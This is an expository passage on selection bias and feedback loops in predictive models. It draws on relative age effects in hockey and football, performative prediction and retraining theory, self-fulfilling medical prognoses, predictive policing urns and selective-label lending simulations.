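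Both explanations predict that late-born draftees will have better careers, so better careers can't show which is right. The number of successful players is more informative than the success rate. The percentages above imply that about 130 Q1 draftees reached 400 games, compared with about 100 from Q4. Roughly equal numbers of Canadian boys are born in the two quarters, so a boy born late in the year was still less likely to be drafted and have a long NHL career. If hardship built skill, the added skill didn't make up for the chances that late-born boys lost.

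A higher bar in youth hockey could also explain why late-born players outperform their draft slots, even if scouts don't overrate older players at 18. Suppose that, among players who reach the draft, those from Q4 are better than those from Q1 by 0.6 on average. Suppose also that half the variation in scouts' ratings within each quarter is luck. The best estimate of a player's ability is then halfway between his rating and the average for his quarter. If two players had equal ratings, the one from Q4 would be better by about 0.3 on average. The teams' mistake would then be ignoring birth date, and training scouts to watch players more carefully wouldn't fully correct it.

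Kang tried to separate the explanations using data on 4,180 esports players whose careers lasted at least five years. Late-born players did not win significantly more prize money or enter significantly more tournaments, which Kang takes as evidence against the underdog hypothesis. But esports as a whole had no birth-date skew, so its late-born players may have faced neither a higher bar nor much extra hardship, in which case both explanations predict no difference.

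In *Relative age effect in high-skill labor markets*, Avugos and Haleva (2026) found no birth-date skew among the 537 players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 2024. Late-born players might have been taller or heavier than the others if they had needed extra size to get through youth basketball, but the study found no significant difference. It did not compare how well late-born players and the others played.

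To distinguish the explanations, researchers would need to measure ability before anyone is selected and then follow everyone, including the children whom coaches reject. They could test the hockey skills of a whole age group, each child on his eighth birthday and again at eighteen. If hardship builds skill, late-born children should improve more than early-born children who were equally skilled at eight and had equally good coaching. If late-born children only face a higher bar for selection, those who succeed should already have stood out at eight. A personality test of adult professionals can't distinguish the explanations, because resilient players may have been resilient before they faced any obstacles.

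### Late developers in Swedish hockey

The reversal also appears for biological maturity. *Selection of the Extremes* (Niklasson, Rietz and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,363 boys who had attended Swedish high schools with certified hockey programmes. For most of them, the researchers could estimate maturity from the percentage of adult height they had reached at about 16.

Early-born and early-maturing boys were more likely to play for the national under-16 team. The team took 19.5% of the Q1 players and 10.3% of the Q4 players. But Q4 players were more likely to reach the NHL: 8.0% of them played at least one game there, compared with 5.1% of Q1 players.

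Relative age was no longer a significant predictor of reaching the NHL in the researchers' model (p = 0.21). This result doesn't rule out a reversal, because only 121 players reached the NHL. The model also compared players with the same record of selection for junior national teams, and relative age had influenced that record.

Late maturity did predict reaching the NHL, regardless of birth date. Players at the 75th percentile for maturity had an estimated odds of reaching the NHL about half to two-thirds those of players at the 25th percentile. As with birth date, selection could explain this. All the boys had already won places at these schools, and the less physically developed ones may have needed more skill to get in.

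Adult size may also contribute. Niklasson and colleagues found that late maturers still had the advantage when compared with boys of equal height at 16. But if two boys are the same height at 16, the later maturer will be taller as an adult, and height is useful in professional hockey.

### How a model learns that being younger helps

Suppose an academy trains a model on the 400 selected children in the example cohort to predict adult ability from birth quarter alone. The model predicts 1.49 for Q1 and 2.12 for Q4, which is correct for those 400 children. The academy then uses it to choose 400 children from the whole cohort of 4,000. All of them come from Q4, and their average ability is zero because Q4 as a whole is no better than any other quarter. About 40 of them are among the 400 most able in the cohort, which is no better than choosing at random, whereas the biased coaches found 317.

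Statisticians call this *collider bias*. Ability and an early birthday both help a child get selected, so among those selected, children with later birthdays tend to have more ability.

A model that also receives the coaches' score gives extra credit to Q4 children too, but in that case the credit correctly cancels the age bonus. A developer therefore can't tell from the sign of a weight whether the model has corrected the selectors' bias or learned a false rule, because that depends on whether the model has the information the selectors used. A hockey model that works well on players with a scouting rank could fail on boys no scout has watched.

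Something like this may have happened with height. In *Model Trees for Identifying Exceptional Players in the NHL Draft*, Schulte, Liu and Li (2018) trained a model only on drafted players to predict which of them would play at least one NHL game within seven years. The model divides players into six groups, starting with their rank on the league's scouting list, and fits separate weights in each group. Height has a negative weight in five of the six, so among otherwise similar draftees, the model usually gives the shorter one a higher chance of playing.

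Selection could explain this result, though Schulte and colleagues do not suggest it. If scouts favor tall players, a short player has to be exceptional to get drafted. In the Swedish data, which include many players no NHL team drafted, an extra 10 cm of height at 16 was associated with nearly three times the odds of reaching the NHL. Build is another possible explanation, since the draft model also includes weight, and a taller player of the same weight is thinner. But the Swedish analysis also accounted for weight, and taller players still had better odds. The smallest of the six groups contained only 13 players, so the model's coefficients for it mean little.

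Treating such a weight as causal would be even worse. A parent might conclude that being the youngest in an age group helps a child, although the number of long careers in each birth quarter suggests the opposite.

### Earlier picks get more games

Games played are a better label than the draft decision, but they also depend on teams' decisions. Deaner and colleagues compared players who scored at the same rate among the 1,459 draftees who reached the NHL. On average, a player drafted 100 slots later played about 69 fewer career games. The researchers attribute this to *escalation*, the tendency of organisations to give more chances to people they have already invested in heavily.

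Another possible reason is that early picks had qualities that scoring rates miss, such as good defending. The estimate stayed at 0.69 when the researchers added controls for position, height and plus-minus (the goals a player's team scores minus the goals it concedes while he is on the ice). This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because teams know more about their players than these statistics show.

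If escalation is the cause, a Q4 player drafted 43 slots too late played about 30 fewer games as a result. A model trained on games played would count those missing games as lower ability, and so learn some of the scouts' bias from an outcome label. Escalation can't have caused the reversal at equal draft slots, because players drafted at the same point benefit from it equally.

This also makes draft models harder to evaluate. Schulte and colleagues' ranking correlated more strongly with the number of NHL games later draftees played than the draft order did (0.58 to 0.72, against 0.43 to 0.51). Some of that advantage may reflect talent that teams overlooked, but the scouting rank is the model's most important feature, and players whom scouts like may get more games regardless of talent. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) makes the same point about basketball, warning that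 a model judged only on career production may get credit for predicting selectors' choices rather than improving on them. The review recommends tracking the team's choice and the opportunities it gave each player separately from what the player contributed.

Scoring rates depend less than games played on how often a coach picks someone. Lemoyne and colleagues compared birth quarters at several percentiles of performance, using data on 7,399 players in junior, college and minor professional leagues and 812 in the NHL. Below the NHL, Q1 players appeared in slightly more games than Q4 players at the 75th percentile (55 against 52), but didn't generally score more points. Among the NHL's best scorers, at the 90th percentile, Q4 players scored 2.9 points per 60 minutes and Q1 players scored 2.4. Most of the other measures showed no clear difference. The reversal therefore doesn't come only from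 counting games, although scoring rates still depend on teammates and on the situations in which a coach uses a player.

### Playing time in Serie A

In Italian football, relatively older players hold more squad places but do not get more playing time. *Relative age selection bias does not translate into a playing-time advantage* (Brustio, Ungureanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 789 players in the 2022–23 squads of Serie A, Italy's top division. Of these, 36.0% were from Q1 and 18.6% from Q4. Q1 players averaged 1,043 minutes and Q4 players 1,314, but playing time varied so much within each quarter that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.16). Players who did not play in any match were disproportionately from Q1, with an odds ratio of 2.7 relative to Q4 (1.4 to 5.0).

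A higher bar for late-born players would produce this pattern if the clubs' weakest squad members came mainly from Q1. The evidence is tentative because minutes also depend on injuries, suspensions and tactics. The researchers describe playing time as a measure of opportunity rather than performance.

The Italian result is compatible with the evidence of escalation in hockey, where NHL teams appeared to favour players they had drafted early, whatever their birth dates. The Serie A study has no comparable measure of how much each club had invested in a player, so it can't show whether expensive signings got more minutes than they deserved. An academy that used Serie A minutes as a training label would avoid an obvious preference for older players, but it might still train its model to predict which players clubs had paid most for.

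### Filling in seasons that nobody played

Missing seasons can distort estimates of how hockey players change with age. Schuckers, Lopez and Macdonald (2021), in *Estimation of Player Aging Curves Using Regression and Imputation*, studied 2,276 NHL forwards. About 63% of them played in the league at 23 or 24, but only about 9% at 36. A curve fitted to the average scoring rate at each age starts to rise at around 33 because the weaker players have left by then and only very good ones remain.

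The researchers tried to correct this by *imputation*, which means filling in missing values with estimates.

1. Fit an ageing curve to the seasons that players actually played, allowing each player his own general level.
2. Use the curve to predict each player's missing seasons, and add random variation.
3. Fit a new curve to the real and imputed seasons together.
4. Replace the imputed values with predictions from the new curve, and fit the curve once more.

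In some versions, they also capped the imputed values because they assumed that a player outside the NHL is unlikely to be as good as its best players.

Imputation without a cap was one of the two most accurate methods when tested on simulated careers, for which the true curve was known. The other used only real seasons but also allowed each player his own level, and its errors were almost identical. The improvement over the naive curve therefore came mainly from comparing each player with himself at different ages. The imputed seasons added little because they were predictions from a model fitted to the same real seasons.

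This approach needs at least one real season to estimate a player's level, and the data included only forwards who had played in the NHL. It can therefore estimate how a retired forward would have scored at 36, but not how a draftee who never played an NHL game, or a late-born boy whom coaches rejected at ten, would have scored.

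## When predictions change the outcomes used for retraining

A model's scores can affect the outcomes of the people it scores. Suppose a regional football association tests all its ten-year-olds each September, scores them with a model, and gives better coaching to those with higher scores. In June its coaches rate how well every child plays, and the association uses these ratings to train a model for the next year's ten-year-olds. No outcomes are missing, but each rating depends partly on the coaching the child received, which depended on the child's score.

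Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, together with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, published a theory of such loops in 2020. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each test. The *distribution map* D(θ) is the data, both features and outcomes, that the world produces when people use model θ. If nobody acted on the scores, D(θ) would be the same for every model. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

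PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is one person's features and outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

In *retraining*, or repeated risk minimization, the association treats the data as fixed. Each round, it finds the model with the smallest loss on the latest data, uses it for a year, then repeats the process. A *performatively stable* model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the smallest loss on the data its use produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

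### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to children. Suppose half the children are quick and half are slow. Without a model, 70% of the quick children and 30% of the slow ones would get a good rating. The model predicts a good-rating rate of 50% plus θ for quick children and 50% minus θ for slow ones. The coaching that follows raises the quick children's rate by a quarter of θ and lowers the slow children's by the same amount.

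The first model predicts that 70% of quick children will get a good rating, but once the association acts on that prediction, 75% do. The next model predicts 75%, and 76.25% get one. Repeated retraining settles at 76.7%, where the prediction matches the result. The optimal model, however, predicts 90% for quick children, of whom only 80% get a good rating. Its average squared error is still lower than the retrained model's (0.170 against 0.179) because its predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Under both models, half of all children get a good rating.

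Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that in general stability does not imply optimality, or vice versa. Stability is easier to check because it requires only the data that one model produces. To show that a model is optimal, its developers would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

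A stable model can still be very bad. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such refusals, a retrained model gives such patients a 0% chance.

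Suppose that better equipment has since raised these patients' survival with ECMO to 30%, and that none survive without it. A model that predicted 30% would also be stable, because the hospital would treat the patients and 30% would live. Its average squared error would be 0.21. The model that predicts 0% has no error, because the hospital doesn't treat the patients and they all die. Performative risk therefore favors the model that leads to more deaths. Prediction error can't show whether a decision was good when the decision determines the outcome.

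### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ/γ < 1.

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
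- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit.

If two associations start with different models, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves every round. A small ε means the model hardly affects the data, and a large γ means a small shift in the data can't move the best fit far.

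Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40% risk for certain patients, doctors treat everyone above 20%, and treatment cuts the risk to 10%. The retrained model then predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating these patients and the risk returns to 40%. The predictions alternate between 10% and 40% forever. A small increase in the prediction, from just below 20% to just above it, cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, so no finite ε describes this system.

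Retraining converges more easily when the model influences only some of the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026) studied retraining on such a mixture in *Partially Performative Prediction*. If half of the association's records came from regions that didn't use its model, the factor εβ/γ would halve, so a loop with a factor of 1.6 would drop to 0.8 and converge. But if those regions group children by the same cut-off date, their ratings contain the same age bonus. Lee and Zrnic also show that when the outside data keep changing, the retrained model lags behind.

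### What retraining converges to

The condition above describes when retraining settles, but not what the final model rewards. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derived an answer for a simple kind of feedback. Let f_t(x) be the score that the model in round t gives to a child with features x, and assume that the child's expected outcome is

E[ Y | X = x ] = αf*(x) + βf_t(x).

The *stable signal* f* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and α is its strength. Here β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss. If β is 0.5, each extra point in a child's score leads to coaching that raises the June rating by half a point.

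The association trains the next model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δ (delta) times the squared score. Such a penalty is a form of *regularization*, which discourages extreme predictions. For children with features x, let m be the expected outcome and a the score the new model will give them. Apart from a constant, training minimises

(a − m)² + δa².

The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Replacing m with the expected outcome gives Hardt's update rule:

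f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t) / (1 + δ).

At the stable point, f_{t+1} equals f_t, so the final score is αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges if |β| < 1 + δ. The final model ranks people in the same order as the stable signal, whatever the first model was.

The rule applies separately to each set of features, so it doesn't matter if the model changes how many children with each set take part, as long as every set still appears in the data.

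Perdomo's theorem applies only when feedback is fairly weak, whereas Hardt's result holds for feedback of any strength if the penalty is large enough. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

An error in the first model may take a long time to fade, however. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, it takes 27 rounds to shrink to a sixteenth of its original size. That is about a month for a website that retrains daily and 27 years for a football association that retrains once a year. With a penalty of δ = 1, the error shrinks by the same factor relative to the signal in seven rounds. The penalty also shrinks all the scores to about a tenth of their former size, but an association that only needs a ranking can ignore that.

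### Inherited and renewed artifacts

Hardt does not discuss birth dates, so applying the formula to them is an inference. This inference assumes that the June ratings follow the equation above. If they do, what happens to an artifact depends on whether it exists only in the first model or also in the new outcomes.

Suppose the association trained its first model on the choices of coaches who favoured boys from one club. Those coaches have since retired, and the new coaches have no such preference. The favouritism is an *inherited artifact*, because it persists only through the old model. The age bonus is a *renewed artifact*. A new group of ten-year-olds starts each September, and the oldest tend to play better in June because of their age. The bonus is therefore part of the stable signal, along with ability.

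With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0, each new weight is half the old weight, plus 1 if the trait belongs to the stable signal.

| Model | Ability | Age bonus | Club favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| After 4 rounds | 1.9375 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 0 |

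After four rounds, only 6.25% of the favouritism is left. The age bonus and the weight on ability have both nearly doubled, so the ratio between them hasn't changed. If the association used these scores to pick 400 children from the example cohort, it would choose 169 from Q1 and 44 from Q4 in every round, as the original coaches did.

The gap between the average scores of Q1 and Q4 children would grow from 0.75 to 1.5, and the spread of scores within each quarter would also double. An auditor who looked only at the gap could wrongly conclude that the model was becoming more biased. The auditor should divide the gap by the spread before comparing one year's model with the next.

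If the association changed its cut-off date, the model would start with a bonus left over from past selections, and retraining would gradually replace it with a new skew. Suppose the final model above uses birth month as a feature, and the cut-off moves from January to September. After four rounds of retraining, the advantage of January births falls from 2 to 0.125, while that of September births rises from zero to 1.875.

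Whether the age bonus is inherited or renewed also depends on the choice of outcome. By eighteen, a few months' difference in age should matter little. If the association waited until then to rate the children, the age bonus in the first model could fade like the club favouritism. But each round would take eight years, so four rounds would take 32. The bonus would also fade completely only if being older had no lasting effects outside the association. If schools and other teams had also given older children better coaching, their advantage at eighteen would be real and independent of the association's model, so retraining would preserve it.

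Hardt also shows that developers can work out the strength of the feedback from three consecutive models, without waiting for the loop to settle. In the table, the weight on ability rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so β is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the first model from the second leaves the stable signal, with weights of 1 on ability, 1 on the age bonus and 0 on favouritism. This method removes the inherited artifact immediately, but it can't separate ability from the age bonus. It also fails if the feedback or the stable signal changes between rounds, for example because the association hires more coaches.

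### Stronger feedback for physical traits

Coaches may not respond to every trait equally. They might give tall, fast children more time in important matches, so that a high score for physique improves a child's June rating more than a high score for skill does. Hardt's more general results allow the feedback to differ between features.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the skill tests measure only ability and the physical tests measure only the age bonus. If the feedback is 0.5 for skill and 0.75 for physique, then without a penalty the final weights are

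1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for skill and 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 for physique.

The first model gave physique and skill equal weight, so retraining has doubled the influence of the age bonus relative to ability. In the example cohort, the number of Q1 children selected would rise from 169 to about 234, while the number of Q4 children would fall from 44 to 13. Most of the change happens slowly, and after four rounds the weight on physique is about 1.6 times the weight on skill.

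The same formula can also make the mix of birth quarters more even. If coaching responded more to skill (0.75) than to physique (0.5), the final weights would be 4 for skill and 2 for physique, and the association would choose 134 children from Q1 and 69 from Q4. These feedback strengths are invented, and real physical tests also measure lasting athletic ability. Whether the mix becomes more or less even depends on which children benefit most from a high score, and an association would have to measure that in its own programme.

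A penalty limits the damage. With δ = 1 in the harmful case, the final weights are 0.67 for skill and 0.8 for physique, so the ratio of physique to skill is 1.2 instead of 2. A larger penalty brings the ratio closer to 1. It can't go below 1, because that is the ratio in the stable signal.

### Does feedback amplify errors?

Many researchers regard feedback as an amplifier. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists the entrenchment of systemic bias among the main dangers of feedback, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that updating a model with new data can start a vicious circle. Hardt, by contrast, describes retraining as a process in which the effect of the first model's errors gradually fades.

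The disagreement arises from different assumptions about whether the stable signal still affects a person's outcome after the model gives that person a low score. In Hardt's equation, it does. A talented child whom the model underrates gets worse coaching but still plays better in June than predicted, which raises the scores of similar children the following year. In the ECMO example, the signal no longer affects the outcomes of patients whom the hospital's threshold excludes from treatment. A patient who could have survived with treatment dies without it, just like one who had no chance, so nothing in the new data raises the prediction.

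The football association is closer to Hardt's assumption, because every child keeps playing and gets a rating. An academy that releases low-scoring children is closer to the hospital, and it also never sees how those children turn out. Even where Hardt's assumption holds, convergence removes only errors that new outcomes contradict. The signal is stable because the model doesn't influence it, but it may not measure the right thing.

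Hardt's result is a theorem about an equation, and a real retraining loop may not follow that equation. Developers can test whether it does with four consecutive models. If the feedback is constant, the changes from one model to the next should shrink by the same ratio each time. If the ratio varies, the forecast of where retraining will end is unreliable.

### A cancer model that looks more accurate as patients die

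People usually monitor a model in use by checking whether its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. In its hypothetical example, based on realistic medical assumptions, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

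Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts they have a low chance of survival and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now treats only the patients radiotherapy doesn't help.

To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

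| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the larger difference between the two groups makes them easier to tell apart. The rise doesn't depend on extreme numbers. In simulations that varied the size of the treatment effect within reasonable limits, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

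A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction can't have changed anyone's chances. But poor calibration doesn't show whether patients are better off. The sepsis model also becomes poorly calibrated, because doctors prevent the low blood pressure it predicts.

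Retraining would then hide the problem. A new cancer model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The model would be stable and perfectly calibrated, but its own data would not show that twice as many of these patients survived when they received radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation. Their results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

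| Previous policy | The model now directs treatment to | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Patients with the best predicted outcomes | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Patients with the best predicted outcomes | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients with the worst predicted outcomes | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients with the worst predicted outcomes | Harm | Benefit |

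The first row resembles a football association that used to coach every child and now coaches only those with high scores. If its model becomes better at separating good players from weak ones, this is probably because the children the association stopped coaching have fallen behind.

Because accuracy can rise or fall, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly. The best evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to randomly selected doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

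### How often doctors' predictions fulfil themselves

The cancer example shows that predictions can be self-fulfilling, but not how often they are. The best evidence comes from two other studies, both of patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. They concern doctors' judgements and medical tests rather than machine learning models, but the loop is the same. Doctors expect a poor recovery, so they withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

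In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts judged each case. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

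That figure counts a patient even if only one expert saw a very small chance of recovery. All the experts put the chance below 10% in 1,228 cases (86%), and they all put it at 10% or more in only 18. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their answers suggest that some patients lost a real but usually small chance of recovery.

In the German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. All of them stayed on life support for at least the first four weeks unless they died sooner. The researchers recorded warning signs such as missing eye reflexes and abnormal brain activity. A year later, 68 patients had died or were severely disabled. No patient with two or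 more warning signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome.

The warning signs therefore seem to reflect real brain injury, which would make them largely a stable signal in Hardt's sense. Goetze and colleagues also compared these patients with 39 others whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. That group's signs were at least as bad as those of the patients who later did poorly, so self-fulfilling decisions are probably not the main reason the signs predict bad outcomes.

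But only 33 patients in the study had a good outcome. Even if having two warning signs wrongly predicted a poor outcome for one in thirty of the patients who could recover, a sample this small might well contain no such case. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which could have influenced treatment after the first four weeks.

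## When the model also decides which outcomes are seen

When an academy uses a model to choose its players, it gets labels only for the players the model selects. If the model wrongly gives slow boys low scores, the academy signs none of them, and the data for the next model contain no slow boys. The mistake can then last indefinitely, as it did in the ECMO example. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a lender whose new data include only the loans its previous model approved.

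### Police patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Crimes that the patrols discover then enter the records used for the next forecast. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated how PredPol, a program used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities, would direct patrols to find drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a simple model.

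Suppose one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B.

1. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
3. If not, the urn stays as it was.

If crime is equally common in both districts, each should get half the patrols, but the urn does not tend towards an even split. Its long-run mix is random and depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, A's long-run share of patrols falls between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. If patrols happen to record less crime in one district early on, that district gets fewer patrols afterwards, so its recorded crime has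 fewer chances to catch up.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn is evenly split, B receives 52.4% of the new balls. Once B has 60% of the balls, it receives 62.3% of the new ones. B's share of the urn keeps rising because its share of new balls is always slightly larger. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

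If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and grows at its average rate, B's share of the balls reaches 90% only after about 350 billion recorded crimes, so early luck is the more realistic danger for two districts this similar. Patrols concentrate much sooner if the districts differ more in crime or if the software discards old records.

The researchers' Oakland simulation used the two districts with the most recorded drug crime, which differed in both their starting number of balls (609 and 379) and their estimated drug crimes per day (3.69 and 2.82). Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. If patrols had been allocated in proportion to crime, they would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days they shifted towards going only there. The same happened when the researchers paired the first district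 with one that had only 7 recorded drug crimes but an estimated 2.36 per day.

Calls from residents reduce the problem because people can report crimes regardless of where police are patrolling. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and about 66% instead of 61% in the second pairing. This removes most of the error, provided that residents of every district report crimes at the true rate.

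Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the rest by discarding some of the discovered crimes, with a larger share discarded from districts that police visit more often. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers a crime on 10% of days in each. The raw records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 in each. This has the same effect as inverse probability weighting, and it also can't help a district that police never visit. When the researchers applied it to PredPol's input, the forecasts remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

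The correction adjusts for how often police visit an area, but not for what they record there. The researchers assume that discovered and reported crimes both match true crime rates, though they acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A as in B, they will find more drugs in A even if drug use is the same, and the corrected records will still show more crime there. The researchers also assume that patrols don't deter crime.

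### Retraining on accepted people only

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, add missing outcomes to the theory of retraining. In each round, events happen in this order:

1. An organisation puts a model into use.
2. People respond to it, which may change their features, their outcomes or both.
3. The organisation sees everyone's features.
4. It scores everyone and accepts those whose scores reach a threshold.
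5. It sees outcomes only for the people it accepted, and trains the next model.

Valdrighi and colleagues use a tiny example to prove that the obvious approach, retraining only on the accepted people, can produce the worst possible error even when step 2 changes nothing.

Their example works equally well with footballers. An academy has 100 applicants, of whom 10 are quick and 90 are slow, and all 100 would succeed if accepted. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and 5. It predicts that quick boys will succeed with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and slow boys with probability 1/(1 + e^θ). The academy accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

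If the academy could see all 100 outcomes, the best weight would be θ = 0. A larger weight would improve the predictions for the 10 quick boys but worsen them for the 90 slow ones. The model would then predict a 50% chance for every boy at θ = 0, so the academy would correctly accept them all.

Suppose instead that the first model has a weight of 1. It predicts a 73% chance of success for quick boys and 27% for slow boys, so the academy accepts only the quick ones. All ten succeed. Retraining on their results raises the weight to 5, which changes the predictions to 99.3% and 0.7%. This is as far from the full-data solution as the model can get. Further retraining leaves it there, so the academy keeps turning away 90 good players a year while every boy it accepts succeeds.

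The example is artificial because the model can't predict a high chance for everyone. A more flexible model could, but the results of ten quick boys wouldn't be evidence for doing so. The example also depends on the first weight. If it is exactly 0, the academy accepts everyone and sees every outcome, and the weight stays at 0.

### A worst-case loss for rejected people

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected people in the training data and assume the worst about the model's errors on them. For each rejected person, the organisation supplies a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of success, much like the bounds on missing outcomes in a fixed dataset. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the person would fail, and Δ the extra loss if the person would succeed. If the true chance of success is α, the expected loss is

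ℓ₀ + αΔ.

This changes in a straight line as α changes, so it is largest at either l or u. The researchers replace it with a smooth function that is always slightly above that maximum:

ℓ₀ + log( e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ) ).

Training then minimises the ordinary loss for accepted people plus this worst-case loss for rejected ones. The researchers call the repeated procedure robust repeated risk minimization.

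In the football example, if the academy knows nothing about slow boys (l = 0 and u = 1), robust retraining gives a weight of about 0.105 instead of 5. The predicted chance is then 52.6% for quick boys and 47.4% for slow boys, close to the 50% that full data would give. But 47.4% is still below the threshold, so the academy rejects all 90 slow boys, just as it did with a weight of 5.

Suppose that retraining with full labels would converge to a stable model, shrinking the distance to it by a factor η each round. Suppose also that each round of robust retraining produces a model within κ of the one that full-label retraining would produce. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that robust retraining then ends up within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, it ends up within 0.2. The bound is tighter when the organisation rejects fewer people or can set narrower limits. Robust retraining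 may still keep changing the model within that distance.

To narrow the limits, the researchers assume that similar people have similar chances of repaying. Suppose accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and each point changes the chance of repayment by at most one percentage point. A rejected applicant with a score of 50 must then have a chance of repayment between 60% and 80%. The limits are wide for people who are unlike anyone the organisation has accepted.

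### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender. The starting distribution of credit scores and the chance of repayment at each score came from real American data. Each of the 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants, and the lender accepted those whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%. An applicant's credit score then rose if their true chance of repayment was above 50% and fell if it was below, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The training objective also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

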